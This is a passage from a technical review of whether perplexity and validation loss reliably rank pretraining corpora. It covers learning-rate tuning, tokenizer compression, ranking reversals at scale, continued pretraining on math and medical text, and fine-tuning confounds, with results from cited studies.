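Corpus A gives the larger improvement at the lower learning rate, but at the higher rate corpus B does, because steps on corpus A overshoot more. Real training takes thousands of steps, so the formula shows only that a reversal is possible.

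### Comparing each corpus at its best settings

Developers often tune the settings before training a large model. Wang and colleagues therefore propose choosing the corpus that gives the lowest validation loss when each corpus has its own best settings:

$$\text{best corpus} = \arg\min_i \; \min_{\lambda} \; L(D_i, \lambda),$$

where *Dᵢ* is a corpus and *λ* is a combination of settings.

An experiment with six mixtures of RedPajama-V2 shows that the learning rate can change which mixture looks best. Between 50% and 100% of each mixture was text that a simple model trained on Wikipedia could predict fairly well, and the rest was text that it predicted badly. Mixtures with more predictable text needed higher learning rates. At a rate of 0.003, the mixture with 70% predictable text seemed best. When each mixture was trained at its own best rate, the 50% mixture beat the 70% mixture by more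 than 0.05 nats, or about 5% in perplexity.

Finding the best settings takes a lot of compute. For their large models, the team searched six learning rates, four batch sizes and three weight decays, or 72 combinations per corpus.

### Training small models very slowly

As an alternative that takes less compute, Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 0.00001 and 0.000001. They learn too slowly to be useful as models, but their losses can still be used to rank the corpora. In the formula above, the *η*² term almost disappears at such low rates, so the ranking depends mainly on *a*.

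Researchers used models with 70 to 125 million parameters to predict how 23 data recipes would rank in models of 774 million and one billion parameters, with the larger models tuned separately for each recipe. The recipes were ten mixtures of the Pile's sources, the six RedPajama-V2 mixtures, four more strictly filtered versions of DCLM, and the standard versions of C4, DCLM and RefinedWeb.

At the usual learning rates, the small models' ranking of the corpora by loss on the Pile had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from the tuned 774-million-parameter model. At rates below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three small architectures. The correlation between the ranking from a 125-million-parameter model trained at a very low rate and the ranking at one billion parameters exceeded 0.95.

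A better correlation also made large errors in choosing a recipe less likely. At the usual learning rates, choosing from the few recipes that did best on small models could lead to a loss more than 0.25 nats above the best available, or a perplexity at least 28% higher. Very low learning rates consistently reduced this gap and improved the agreement between small and large models on nearly all the individual Pile sources and benchmarks.

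The method was not very sensitive to other choices. The correlation stayed above 0.90 across the batch sizes and weight decays tested. In a smaller test with 14 recipes, it stayed above 0.85 when the small models trained on up to 160 tokens per parameter instead of 20. With the lowest learning rates, the correlation was already above 0.95 after 27% of the training steps, so the runs could stop early.

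However, these correlations mostly compare loss in small models with loss in large ones. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the recipe with the lowest tuned loss also had the highest task accuracy. They explain that, at very low rates, the ranking mainly reflects how closely the training text resembles the validation text. Ten of the 23 recipes come from the Pile, which also supplied the validation text, so the method may still favor those ten.

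### What the theorem proves

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about random-feature models, which are simple two-layer networks. The first layer's weights are random, and training adjusts only the second layer.

Suppose two corpora would give different validation losses in an infinitely wide network that had learned each one perfectly. According to the theorem, their losses in a finite network will have the same order, on average over random initializations and data, if the network is wide enough and trains for enough steps at a low enough learning rate. The infinitely wide network is a proxy for a large, well-tuned model.

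The proof makes four main assumptions about each corpus:

- Every input has exactly one correct output.
- Every possible input has some chance of appearing in the corpus.
- An infinitely wide network could represent the correct outputs exactly, and its random features are varied enough to learn them.
- With a wide enough network and long enough training, the learning rate that is best for validation loss also lets the network fit the training data perfectly.

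Ordinary text does not meet the first assumption, because the same opening words can have many reasonable continuations. A corpus with no LaTeX or code would not meet the second. The theorem also requires the network to get close to its final solution, so it sets a minimum learning rate, which falls as the number of steps grows. The recommended runs on language models stop long before the network gets that close. The theorem therefore makes the method plausible, but the 23-recipe experiment is much stronger evidence that it works for language models.

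### Large differences usually survive

Other experiments suggest that changing the learning rate rarely reverses large differences between corpora. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM, compares three corpora under five combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The table gives the average score of billion-parameter models on 22 tasks.

| Settings | C4 | RedPajama | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
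| Standard (learning rate 0.003) | 23.7 | 25.7 | 30.2 |
| Learning rate ten times lower | 22.1 | 23.0 | 26.3 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | 22.7 | 26.0 | 29.0 |
| Weight decay ten times lower | 21.8 | 23.0 | 28.3 |
| Weight decay ten times higher | 21.8 | 22.5 | 27.1 |

When the team changed the learning rate, they changed the weight decay by the same factor in the opposite direction. The order was the same every time, although DCLM's lead over RedPajama varied from 3.0 to 5.3 points. On a wider set of tasks, C4 beat RedPajama once, by 0.1 points. These corpora differ from one another far more than DCLM differs from its stricter version, which probably explains why their order was more stable.

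The best learning rate may not vary much between corpora either. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, fitted a formula for it that uses only the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307}.$$

The formula, used with a similar one for batch size, gave losses within 0.25% of the best found on each of three mixtures: one with English and Chinese, one with 32% code and one with 57% code. At a loss of 2.5 nats, 0.25% is about 0.006 nats, which would matter only for corpora that were nearly tied. Zhou and colleagues also found that the best learning rate stayed largely the same when they changed the proportions of web text and higher-quality text.

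Even when the learning rate affects the choice of data, the resulting change in loss may be small. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026) describes a method that uses LoRA training to choose how much new data to add to a mixture. Halving or doubling the LoRA learning rate changed the chosen share of new data by about 5 percentage points, but changed the final loss by no more than 0.001 nats.

One check is to train on each corpus at three learning rates around the usual one. If the same corpus does best at all three, the choice of rate probably does not explain its lead. If the best corpus changes with the rate, the learning rate needs to be tuned separately for each corpus. The check should cover both perplexity and task scores, since the learning rate can distort both.

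### When fixed settings are the right test

Many teams train with fixed settings. A team that plans to use a published training recipe unchanged needs to know which corpus works best with that recipe. In the RedPajama-V2 example, the 70% mixture would be the right choice for a team committed to a learning rate of 0.003, although the team could get a better model by changing both the rate and the mixture.

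Fixed settings also make public comparisons easier to interpret. If every participant tuned the settings, a win might come from a larger tuning budget. *DataComp* (2023) describes a benchmark for image-text datasets that fixes the training settings to keep the focus on data and prevent differences in tuning from affecting the results.

The same learning rate does not suit small and large models equally well. Under the formula from *Predictable Scale*, the best learning rate for a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training tokens is only 39% as high. A rate that is ideal for the large model would be too low for the small one, so the corpus that performs best in the small runs could differ from the one that performs best in the large runs, even if the team never tunes for individual corpora. Such a team would get a better test by adjusting the learning rate for model size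 and token budget, then using the adjusted rate for every corpus.

### Equal tokens, unequal bytes

Even with the right learning rate, models trained on equal numbers of tokens may see different amounts of text, because tokenizers compress some kinds of text better than others. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), a study of ten tokenizers, found that compression was about 25% better for essays than for technical text.

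The differences can be much larger between languages or between prose and code. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) gives the average number of bytes per token for a tokenizer designed for Indian languages as well as English. The last two columns below follow from those averages.

| Text | Bytes per token | Text in 100 billion tokens | Tokens needed for 339 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.91 | 491 GB | 69 billion |
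| Code | 3.39 | 339 GB | 100 billion |
| Mathematics | 3.32 | 332 GB | 102 billion |
| Indian scripts | 1.83 | 183 GB | 185 billion |

A 100-billion-token English corpus contains 45% more bytes of text than a code corpus with the same number of tokens. The size of this gap depends on the tokenizer. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) explains that a tokenizer compresses a domain better if it was trained on data from that domain. On code, the tokenizer of InCoder, a programming model, uses 26% fewer tokens than Llama's, so the same number of tokens would cover about 35% more code.

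The extra text could improve both perplexity and task scores, but probably not by much. In the experiments with web addresses, training a standard model on 50% more tokens improved its perplexity by only about 2% and its average task score by 1 point, even though it also had 50% more predictions to learn from. None of the experiments discussed here shows that unequal bytes alone reversed a ranking.

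Compression also affects perplexity when the test texts differ. At 0.8 bits per byte and the compression rates above, perplexity is 15.2 on English and 6.6 on code, although the model predicts each byte equally well on average. Reporting bits per byte removes this distortion but does not correct for unequal amounts of training text.

Equalising bytes corrects for the difference in the amount of text, but makes token counts and compute unequal. To match 339 GB of code, the English model would train on 69 billion tokens and use about 31% less compute. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) recommends keeping the ratio of training bytes to parameters the same when moving a training recipe to a new tokenizer, because the best ratio stayed roughly constant across compression rates. This supports counting bytes, although the evidence comes from comparing tokenizers, not corpora.

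Equal byte counts can also hold unequal amounts of content, because UTF-8, the usual text encoding, uses three bytes per character for most Indian scripts and one for English. For corpora in the same language, a team could compare the models at equal tokens and again at equal bytes. If the same corpus produces the better model both times, compression does not explain the result.

### Leads that disappear at larger budgets

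A corpus may also be better for a small training run but worse for a large one. Suppose that validation loss falls with the number of training tokens *T*, in billions, as follows (the numbers are invented):

$$L_A = 2.60 + \frac{1.0}{\sqrt{T}}, \qquad L_B = 2.50 + \frac{1.8}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

| Training tokens | Perplexity, corpus A | Perplexity, corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 16.4 | 17.5 |
| 64 billion | 15.3 | 15.3 |
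| 100 billion | 14.9 | 14.6 |

Perplexity falls faster early in training on corpus A, but corpus B has the lower limiting perplexity and overtakes A at 64 billion tokens. Someone comparing them at 25 billion tokens would choose A, which is the worse corpus for a run longer than 64 billion tokens, even if the settings were identical and the corpora had equal bytes.

Experiments with filtered web text show a similar pattern in task scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces BETR, a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. The team kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of a web corpus by tokens and trained models of many sizes on each selection, without repeating data. They then fitted curves to the average accuracy on ten benchmarks. The best percentage to keep rose with training compute *C*, measured in floating-point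 operations:

$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5}\, C^{0.25}.$$

The estimated best percentage of the data to keep is 4% at 10²⁰ operations, 13% at 10²² and 22% at 10²³. A team that compared the 3% and 30% selections at 10²⁰ operations would choose the stricter filter, although the looser one should be better at 10²³. With model size fixed, the best percentage rose much more slowly as the number of tokens increased, which suggests that model size was the main cause of the rise.

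After allowing for noise, Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend when they varied the strictness of their quality filter. They suggest that their finding disagrees with the BETR conclusions because those conclusions rely on extrapolation. The two teams also used different filters, so both results could be right.

Nezhurina and colleagues observed another change of ranking without extrapolating. They also trained three smaller sizes of model on their nine corpora, again with 300 billion tokens each. MixtureVitae, which contains a lot of mathematics, code and instruction data, ranked eighth with 130-million-parameter models but fourth with 1.7-billion-parameter models. The rankings of the conventional web-based corpora were broadly stable.

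At the larger size, MixtureVitae's average was within 0.01 of FineWeb-Edu's because it scored much higher on two tasks, MMLU (0.39 against 0.26) and CommonsenseQA (0.49 against 0.21). On the other nine tasks, FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59. The smallest models may have been unable to benefit from the instruction data on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The team also used the same training procedure for all four sizes, and its settings may have affected the change in rank.

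Filtered corpora can also lose their lead because they run out of new text and start to repeat. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) shows this in models trained on images and captions. Filtered data gave 7.5% higher average accuracy after 128 million training iterations, but unfiltered data was better beyond 450 million, by which point the model had seen each filtered example about 32 times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that unfiltered Common Crawl also overtakes filtered versions for language models when there is enough compute and a limited supply of text.

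There is less evidence that perplexity rankings change with model size. *Domain2Vec* (2025) compares mixtures of C4 and Knowledge Pile in models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The ranking of mixtures by loss on each validation text was almost the same at both sizes, though it varied greatly between texts. The ranking by perplexity on one text may therefore stay the same across model sizes while the ranking by task scores changes.

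The most direct control is to compare the corpora at the planned budget. If that takes too much compute, training at two or three smaller budgets can show whether the leading corpus's advantage is shrinking. Each small run should repeat its data about as often as the full run will. A shrinking advantage is a reason to test both corpora at a larger scale, though their ranking may not reverse.

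## Continued pretraining on specialised domains

The result of continued pretraining depends on the starting model as well as the added corpus. Further training on mathematical or medical text usually lowers perplexity on text from that domain. Task scores may not improve as much, because they also depend on what the model had already learned and how much of that it retains.

### How the starting model affects the comparison

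Two corpora of equal size can contain different amounts of text that the starting model hasn't seen. If each has 10 billion tokens, and the model has already seen 80% of corpus A but only 10% of corpus B, then corpus A adds 2 billion unseen tokens and corpus B adds 9 billion. Researchers often can't check for this overlap. For example, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained the mathematical model Llemma from Code Llama, a programming model built on Llama 2, and Llama 2's training data is undisclosed.

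The test text has the same problem. Researchers can hold a document out of the added corpus, but the starting model may have seen it years earlier. It therefore helps to measure perplexity before the added training as well as after it, and to calculate the fall in loss:

$$\Delta L = \ln\frac{\text{perplexity before}}{\text{perplexity after}}.$$

*ProofNet* (2023) gives both figures for two Pythia models that were pretrained on the Pile and then trained further on the proof-pile, a collection of mathematical text, mostly arXiv papers. The table shows their perplexity on held-out arXiv mathematics.

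| Starting model | Before | After | Fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 3.82 | 3.17 | 0.19 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3.36 | 3.12 | 0.07 |

The larger model ended with the lower perplexity but improved less from the added text, perhaps because it had already learned more from the arXiv papers in the Pile. If two corpora are compared using the same starting model and test text, the correction subtracts the same amount from both results and doesn't change their order. It can change the order when the starting models or test texts differ.

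Continued pretraining can also damage abilities the model already had, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a general 1.3-billion-parameter model on a mostly English mathematical corpus. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English, rose from 2.9% to 14.3%. The model also improved on an easy Chinese set, but its score on Gaokao-MathQA, a harder set of Chinese exam questions, fell from 17.9% to 11.7%, a loss that perplexity on English mathematics would not have revealed.

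In *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models*, Faroz (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on up to a billion tokens of educational web pages. Training loss was 2.12 after 400 million tokens and 2.03 after a billion. Accuracy on BoolQ fell by 5% of its original value, and accuracy on WinoGrande fell from 52.4% to 50.8%. The reported 8% gain on MMLU was a rise from 23.0% to 24.9%, which is still no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

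Another complication is that developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, then usually raise it again when they continue. For the smaller Llemma model, Azerbayev and colleagues raised it to 0.0001 over 500 steps, then gradually lowered it. Faroz summarises earlier research which found that raising the rate helps a model learn the new text, and that a constant rate can reduce forgetting.

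How much a model seems to forget depends on which checkpoint serves as the baseline. Shao and colleagues built their 7-billion-parameter mathematical model from a programming model, using a checkpoint saved just before its learning rate fell. That checkpoint scored 52.6% on the programming benchmark MBPP, and the mathematical model scored the same, so it had lost nothing on this benchmark relative to its starting point. But the finished programming model scored 60.4%, which was 7.8 points higher than the mathematical model.

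To limit forgetting, developers often mix some general text into the new training data. Faroz cites work in which 1% to 5% of the original data was enough to help. Azerbayev and colleagues used 5%, made up of programming code and text from the Pile, which served as a substitute for Llama 2's undisclosed data. The share needs to be the same for every corpus, because a run with 5% general text and a run with 30% can add the same number of tokens but very different amounts of domain text.

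Mixing training data from different domains can help one use of a skill and hurt another. Shao and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens of mathematics in each of the runs below, but varied whether and when it also trained on 400 billion tokens of code.

| Training | GSM8K, written solutions | GSM8K, Python programs | MATH, Python programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 20.5% | 11.4% | 6.5% |
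| Code first, then mathematics | 21.9% | 17.4% | 9.4% |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

Mixing code into the mathematics data gave the best results when the model could solve problems by writing programs, but the worst when it had to write out the solution. After code training alone, the model had scored 10.0% on MATH with Python, so the later training on mathematics slightly reduced that score. The runs used the same number of mathematics tokens but different amounts of total training, which probably explains part of the difference between the first row and the others.

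The way software cuts documents into training sequences can affect the result. The usual method joins documents end to end and splits them at fixed lengths. *Improving Continual Pre-training Through Seamless Data Packing* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a method that avoids most of the cuts. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on a news classification task after fine-tuning was 90.4% with the new method and 89.4% with the usual one. With GPT-2 large, the usual method left accuracy on the same task lower than it had been before any added training. A corpus of long documents could therefore do worse for reasons unrelated to its content.

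### Mathematical corpora at equal token counts

Mathematics provides one of the clearest tests, because several teams published competing corpora in 2023 and 2024. Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) introduced *OpenWebMath*, a corpus of 14.7 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, many of them from question-and-answer forums. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 14.7 billion tokens from each of four sources: OpenWebMath, the Pile, ProofPile (the collection used in *ProofNet*), and an equal mixture of ProofPile and OpenWebMath. These models started from random weights, so the comparison avoids the complications described above, but later teams used the same corpora for continued pretraining.

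Paster and colleagues measured perplexity on the text of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH (a set of competition problems). They measured accuracy on the easiest algebra questions from MATH and on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems they used to test coding ability.

| Training corpus | Perplexity on MATH algebra | Perplexity on GSM8K | Easy algebra | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 1.98 | 2.20 | 2.8% | 9.8% |
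| ProofPile | 1.72 | 2.24 | 2.8% | 8.0% |
| OpenWebMath | 1.65 | 1.91 | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| Equal mixture | 1.62 | 1.90 | 5.1% | 13.2% |

Perplexity correctly separates the two corpora that contain OpenWebMath from the two that don't, but it is less reliable within each pair. The model trained on the mixture has lower perplexity on both benchmarks than the model trained on OpenWebMath alone, but also lower accuracy on both tasks. The ProofPile model's perplexity on algebra is 13% lower than the Pile model's, yet the two models solved the same share of easy algebra questions.

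One reason may be that ProofPile includes text from the MATH dataset, since a corpus usually has an advantage on test text from its own sources. GSM8K is not among ProofPile's listed sources, and ProofPile did slightly worse than the Pile on both GSM8K and MultiArith.

The accuracies are very noisy. They are consistent with a test of 178 algebra questions, on which the four models answered 5, 5, 10 and 9 correctly. The one-question difference between OpenWebMath and the mixture is not meaningful. When the team took the most common of 16 answers to each question, the mixture scored 10.1% and OpenWebMath 9.6%.

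Paster and colleagues also tested Pythia 1.4B, which has the same architecture but was trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. Its perplexity on GSM8K was 1.94, slightly worse than the OpenWebMath model's 1.91, but it scored 21.8% on MultiArith, about 5 points higher. Its general training, which was twenty times as long, seems to have helped with these problems in a way that perplexity on mathematical text did not reflect.

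### Choosing the Llemma mixture by perplexity

For *Llemma*, Azerbayev and colleagues combined OpenWebMath with arXiv papers and mathematical code in a corpus called Proof-Pile-2. It has 55 billion tokens, with 29 billion from arXiv, 15 billion from web pages and 11 billion from code. To decide how often to use each source, they briefly continued training Code Llama 7B on each of six mixtures. They chose the mixture with the lowest perplexity on the MATH training set, which they treated as high-quality held-out text.

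| arXiv : web : code | Share from arXiv | Share from the web | Perplexity on MATH training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:4:1 | 29% | 57% | 1.478 |
| 2:4:2 | 25% | 50% | 1.482 |
| 4:4:2 | 40% | 40% | 1.485 |
| 4:4:1 | 44% | 44% | 1.487 |
| 4:2:1 | 57% | 29% | 1.487 |
| 4:2:2 | 50% | 25% | 1.489 |

The two mixtures with the most web text had the lowest perplexity overall, and the better of them also had the lowest perplexity in each of the dataset's seven branches of mathematics. But the gap between the best and worst mixtures is only 0.7%, or 0.007 nats per token. Azerbayev and colleagues give no estimate of noise and no task scores for the five rejected mixtures, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the choice of mixture improved the final model's answers.

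MATH problems are much closer to the target tasks than a general sample of mathematical text, so this was a sensible test, but it may have favoured mixtures with more web text. The team searched for shared runs of 30 words and found that 348 MATH test problems overlapped with OpenWebMath and only 3 with the code. The MATH training problems probably appear on similar web pages, which would lower perplexity for those mixtures.

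Overlap between test questions and training data doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. On the hardest MATH questions, the larger Llemma model answered 6.1% correctly when the problem or solution overlapped with the training data and 6.4% when neither did. Of 100 overlapping web pages that the team examined, 41 contained no solution.

The short test runs also repeated the data less than the final run did. At the chosen ratio, the planned 200 billion tokens would include about seven passes over the web pages but only two over the arXiv papers. This difference between the test runs and the final run could have distorted the choice of ratio, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' pilot run.

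Llemma 7B scored 18.0% on MATH and 36.4% on GSM8K, compared with 4.5% and 10.5% for Code Llama 7B, the model it was trained from. Code Llama scored below chance on multiple-choice science questions and SAT mathematics, largely because it often failed to end its reasoning with a valid answer. Some of Llemma's gain on those tests may therefore come from learning to complete an answer, which has little effect on perplexity averaged over whole documents.

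### Whether arXiv papers help

Shao and colleagues compared four mathematical corpora by training the same general 1.3-billion-parameter model on each for a further 150 billion tokens. The corpora included their own DeepSeekMath Corpus, drawn from Common Crawl, and MathPile, which takes more than 85% of its text from arXiv. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering test problems, including those in CMATH, a set of school problems in Chinese.

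| Added corpus | Unique tokens | Average passes | GSM8K | MATH | CMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.9% | 3.0% | 12.3% |
| MathPile | 8.9B | 17 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6B | 11 | 11.5% | 8.9% | 16.8% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9B | 2.9 | 14.3% | 11.2% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus | 120.2B | 1.2 | 23.8% | 13.6% | 41.5% |

The model trained on MathPile scored lower on seven of the eight benchmarks than the model with no added training. Its only gain was 0.3 points on MATH.

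Repetition alone is unlikely to explain this failure. The OpenWebMath model made 11 passes over its corpus, also far more than the four or so that usually do little harm, and its GSM8K score still rose by 8.6 points. Repetition also doesn't fully explain the DeepSeekMath Corpus's lead, because the model trained on it was already ahead of the Proof-Pile-2 model after 50 billion tokens, when the latter had made about one pass over its corpus.

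Shao and colleagues conclude that training on arXiv papers did not notably improve results on any mathematical benchmark they used. In *ProofNet*, by contrast, training on mostly arXiv papers cut perplexity on held-out arXiv mathematics by 17% for the smaller model. Together, these results suggest that a team choosing a corpus by perplexity on research papers could pick one that barely improves performance on school and competition problems. Research papers rarely work through everyday word problems. Marin's short runs with arXiv papers showed a similar mismatch between loss and task scores.

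The conclusion applies only to these benchmarks. ArXiv papers could still help with tasks such as summarising research, and arXiv text made up 10% of the data for the team's own 7-billion-parameter model. The table also doesn't show that arXiv text is useless in a mixture. Proof-Pile-2, which contains OpenWebMath, arXiv papers and code, gave higher scores than OpenWebMath alone on GSM8K and MATH, although the added code or the smaller number of repeats might explain the difference.

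### Following a model through twelve scientific fields

In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) tested whether perplexity shows how much a model knows about artificial intelligence research as it trains on other subjects. They trained Llama2-7B on 12 subjects from M2D2, a collection of scientific and general texts divided by subject. The model trained on one subject after another, from the least to the most similar to AI research. After each subject, they measured its perplexity on held-out AI papers.

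Perplexity counts every token in those papers, including words such as "the" and "however" that say nothing about AI. As an alternative, Sharma and colleagues measured how well the model predicts technical terms:

1. Extract about 300 key phrases, such as "reinforcement learning", from the abstracts of papers in the field.
2. Find sentences in full papers that are close in meaning to each phrase.
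3. List the technical terms that are common in those sentences but not in nearly every other topic.
4. Cut each sentence just before one of these terms.
5. Give the model the incomplete sentence and find the position of the correct next token in its list of guesses.

One sentence about reinforcement learning stops after "Experience", and the correct continuation is "Replay", which completes the name of a training technique. If "Replay" is the model's third most likely token, the rank is 3, and lower ranks are better. When a term has several tokens, the software ranks each one after giving the model the correct earlier tokens, then averages the ranks.

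A few very bad guesses could dominate the average, so the team discards the highest and lowest 20% of ranks before taking the mean. For ranks of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 4,000, the ordinary mean is 803, but the trimmed mean is 4.3.

To check the measure, the team had Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, write a separate set of incomplete sentences about AI. Over the sequence of 12 subjects, results on these sentences changed in line with the current subject's similarity to AI research, and the ranks of technical terms changed in a similar way. Perplexity on AI papers did not clearly correlate with results on Claude's sentences, and the team calls it an often misleading guide to the model's knowledge.

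Perplexity did somewhat better when the team trained separate copies of Llama2-7B on different subjects, including AI, computational linguistics, culture and materials science. The correlation with Claude's sentences was 0.97 for the ranks of common technical terms, 0.89 for a version that favours rarer terms, and weaker for perplexity. But perplexity agreed well with the reference across six unrelated base models tested on economics, which fits the earlier pattern of strong correlations among models that differ widely in ability.

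The evidence against perplexity has limits. The reference test and the new measure are both based on completing sentences with technical terms, so they would tend to agree even if neither predicted performance on practical tasks. The team compared its measure with 281 sentences taken by hand from a deep learning textbook and found a correlation of 0.99, but that comparison used only six models and the same sentence-completion format. The sequence was also run only once, on one model, with the subjects in one order.

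The M2D2 subjects differ in size, so the team also trained GPT2-XL, an older model, for an equal number of steps on each subject. Perplexity usually followed the expected order but gave odd results for two training paths, including the one on computational linguistics. The experiment also showed that the effects of earlier training can persist. Among models that finished on materials science, one that had first trained on AI papers was much better at AI terms than one that had not.

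Sharma and colleagues still measure domain knowledge using only a model's predictions, but their results suggest concentrating on the tokens that require such knowledge. Training can also concentrate on selected tokens. Faroz describes Rho-1, a model whose developers skipped uninformative tokens during continued pretraining on 15 billion tokens of mathematics. It scored up to 30% higher on mathematics problems than a standard model trained on the same text.

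### Small changes to the same corpus

In *Every Part Has Its Role* (October 2026), Iyer and Shani compared perplexity gains with accuracy gains in more models. They continued training Llama-3-8B on arXiv abstracts, news, YouTube comments or all three, and added copies of sentences with a word replaced by a related one. In "The tired coach ran home", for example, "coach" might become "trainer", or "ran" might become the more general "moved".

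The 64 models differed in the type of word replaced, whether the replacement was a synonym or a broader term, and whether it came from a dictionary or from a language model given the sentence. Each had a comparison model trained on the same source sentences. To keep the amount of training equal, the comparison corpus repeated the original sentences instead of adding reworded ones. The two corpora therefore matched in volume but not in unique text, so part of any improvement might come from avoiding exact repetition.

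Iyer and Shani calculated each model's average improvement in perplexity on four evaluation corpora and in accuracy on seven classification tasks. They fine-tuned every model with LoRA before testing it on the tasks.

| Source of replacement words | Correlation | *p*-value | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.38 | 0.033 | 14% |
| Dictionary | 0.30 | 0.096 | 9% |

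Models that improved more on perplexity tended to gain more accuracy, but there were many exceptions. Some models improved on perplexity and got worse on the tasks, and others did the opposite. Each correlation is based on only 32 models, so its true value is uncertain. If the models are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.04 to 0.64 and −0.05 to 0.59.

The arXiv models show how perplexity and accuracy can diverge. The added sentences made the models' perplexity 8.2% worse on average, but replacing verbs with broader terms in the arXiv corpus raised average accuracy by 4.5 points. Much of that gain may come from GLUE, an unstable benchmark of language understanding. Iyer and Shani report that the same kind of replacement raised the GLUE score by 30.9 points, which alone would add 4.4 points to a seven-task average. Swings this large could weaken the correlation even if perplexity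 predicted performance on the other six tasks well.

These correlations come from comparing each reworded corpus with a repeated version of itself. They don't show how often lower perplexity would indicate the better corpus when comparing arXiv abstracts with news, which differ much more in content.

### Continued models against models trained from scratch

Perplexity can be especially misleading when one model starts from pretrained weights and another from random ones. *The Word and the Way* (He, Frei and Schmitt, 2026) trained three German medical models on the same 13.5 GB of text for 100,000 steps. The first continued from GeistBERT, a general German model. The other two started from random weights, one with GeistBERT's vocabulary and one with a new medical vocabulary.

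All three are masked language models, which learn to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Their perplexities are therefore not comparable with those of models that predict each token only from the text before it, but they are still useful for tracking a single model's progress during training.

At the start, the continued model had a perplexity of 12.64 on held-out documents, while the other two had perplexities of 57,434.5 and 56,343.3. Those two had not learned anything yet, so with vocabularies of about 52,000 tokens they did no better than uniform guessing. Their initial perplexities are not evidence about the medical corpus or about how good the models would become.

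Most of the gap closed within the first 5,000 steps, as the models trained from scratch fell from perplexities in the thousands to around 10. After 40,000 to 50,000 steps, all three models had perplexities between about 2 and 4, although the continued model's was the lowest throughout. The model with the medical vocabulary usually had the highest, but that comparison is unreliable because its tokens are different.

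He and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to classify medical documents. In the CLEF task, a model assigns disease codes to summaries of planned animal experiments. In JSynCC, it assigns medical specialties to case reports.

| Starting point | CLEF (F1) | JSynCC (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GeistBERT | 76.0 | 94.2 |
| Random weights, general vocabulary | 89.2 | 94.6 |
| Random weights, medical vocabulary | 88.3 | 92.2 |

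The model with the lowest perplexity had the worst CLEF score, about 13 points below the model trained from scratch with the same vocabulary. It also did worse than GeistBERT itself, which scored 80.7 without the added medical training. He and colleagues suggest that patterns learned from general text interfered with the task. However, they trained only one model with each strategy, so chance variation in pretraining or fine-tuning could also explain the result.

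The team also tested how well the models find diagnoses, drugs and treatments in medical text. These results may be unreliable, because the published table gives identical precision, recall and F1 figures for different models in several places, which suggests copying errors.

The three models were trained on the same amount of added medical text, but their total training text differed greatly because GeistBERT and its predecessor had already trained on more than a terabyte of German. The held-out documents came from the same medical collection as the training data. About 39% of that collection, by size, consists of American hospital notes that the team translated by machine, so low perplexity partly reflects how well a model predicts machine-translated German.

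A comparison is fairer once both learning curves have flattened and both learning rate schedules have ended. It should also include the general model before continued pretraining. Without that baseline, He and colleagues could not have seen that continued pretraining coincided with a lower CLEF score.

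## Perplexity and performance after fine-tuning

He and colleagues fine-tuned their medical models on labelled documents before testing them. Fine-tuning can change which pretraining corpus looks better, because a benchmark score depends partly on whether a model has seen similar tasks. In 2025, two research teams tested whether perplexity predicts performance after fine-tuning and reached opposite conclusions. One compared 50 variants of a single model and found perplexity misleading. The other compared 61 public models of many sizes and found that perplexity agreed well with task scores.

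### How fine-tuning evens out familiarity with a task

Some pretraining corpora contain many quizzes, worked problems or instructions with answers. A model trained on one of these may do well on a benchmark because it has learned how to respond to the format, even if it knows no more about the subject than other models. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much this matters using 56 base models (pretrained but not instruction-tuned) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

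The team compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report putting instruction data into pretraining. They fitted each benchmark's accuracy *A* with

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r,$$

where *C* is pretraining compute, *cₑ* is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

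They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' leads on both benchmarks shrank to 0.5 points. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already seen similar material.

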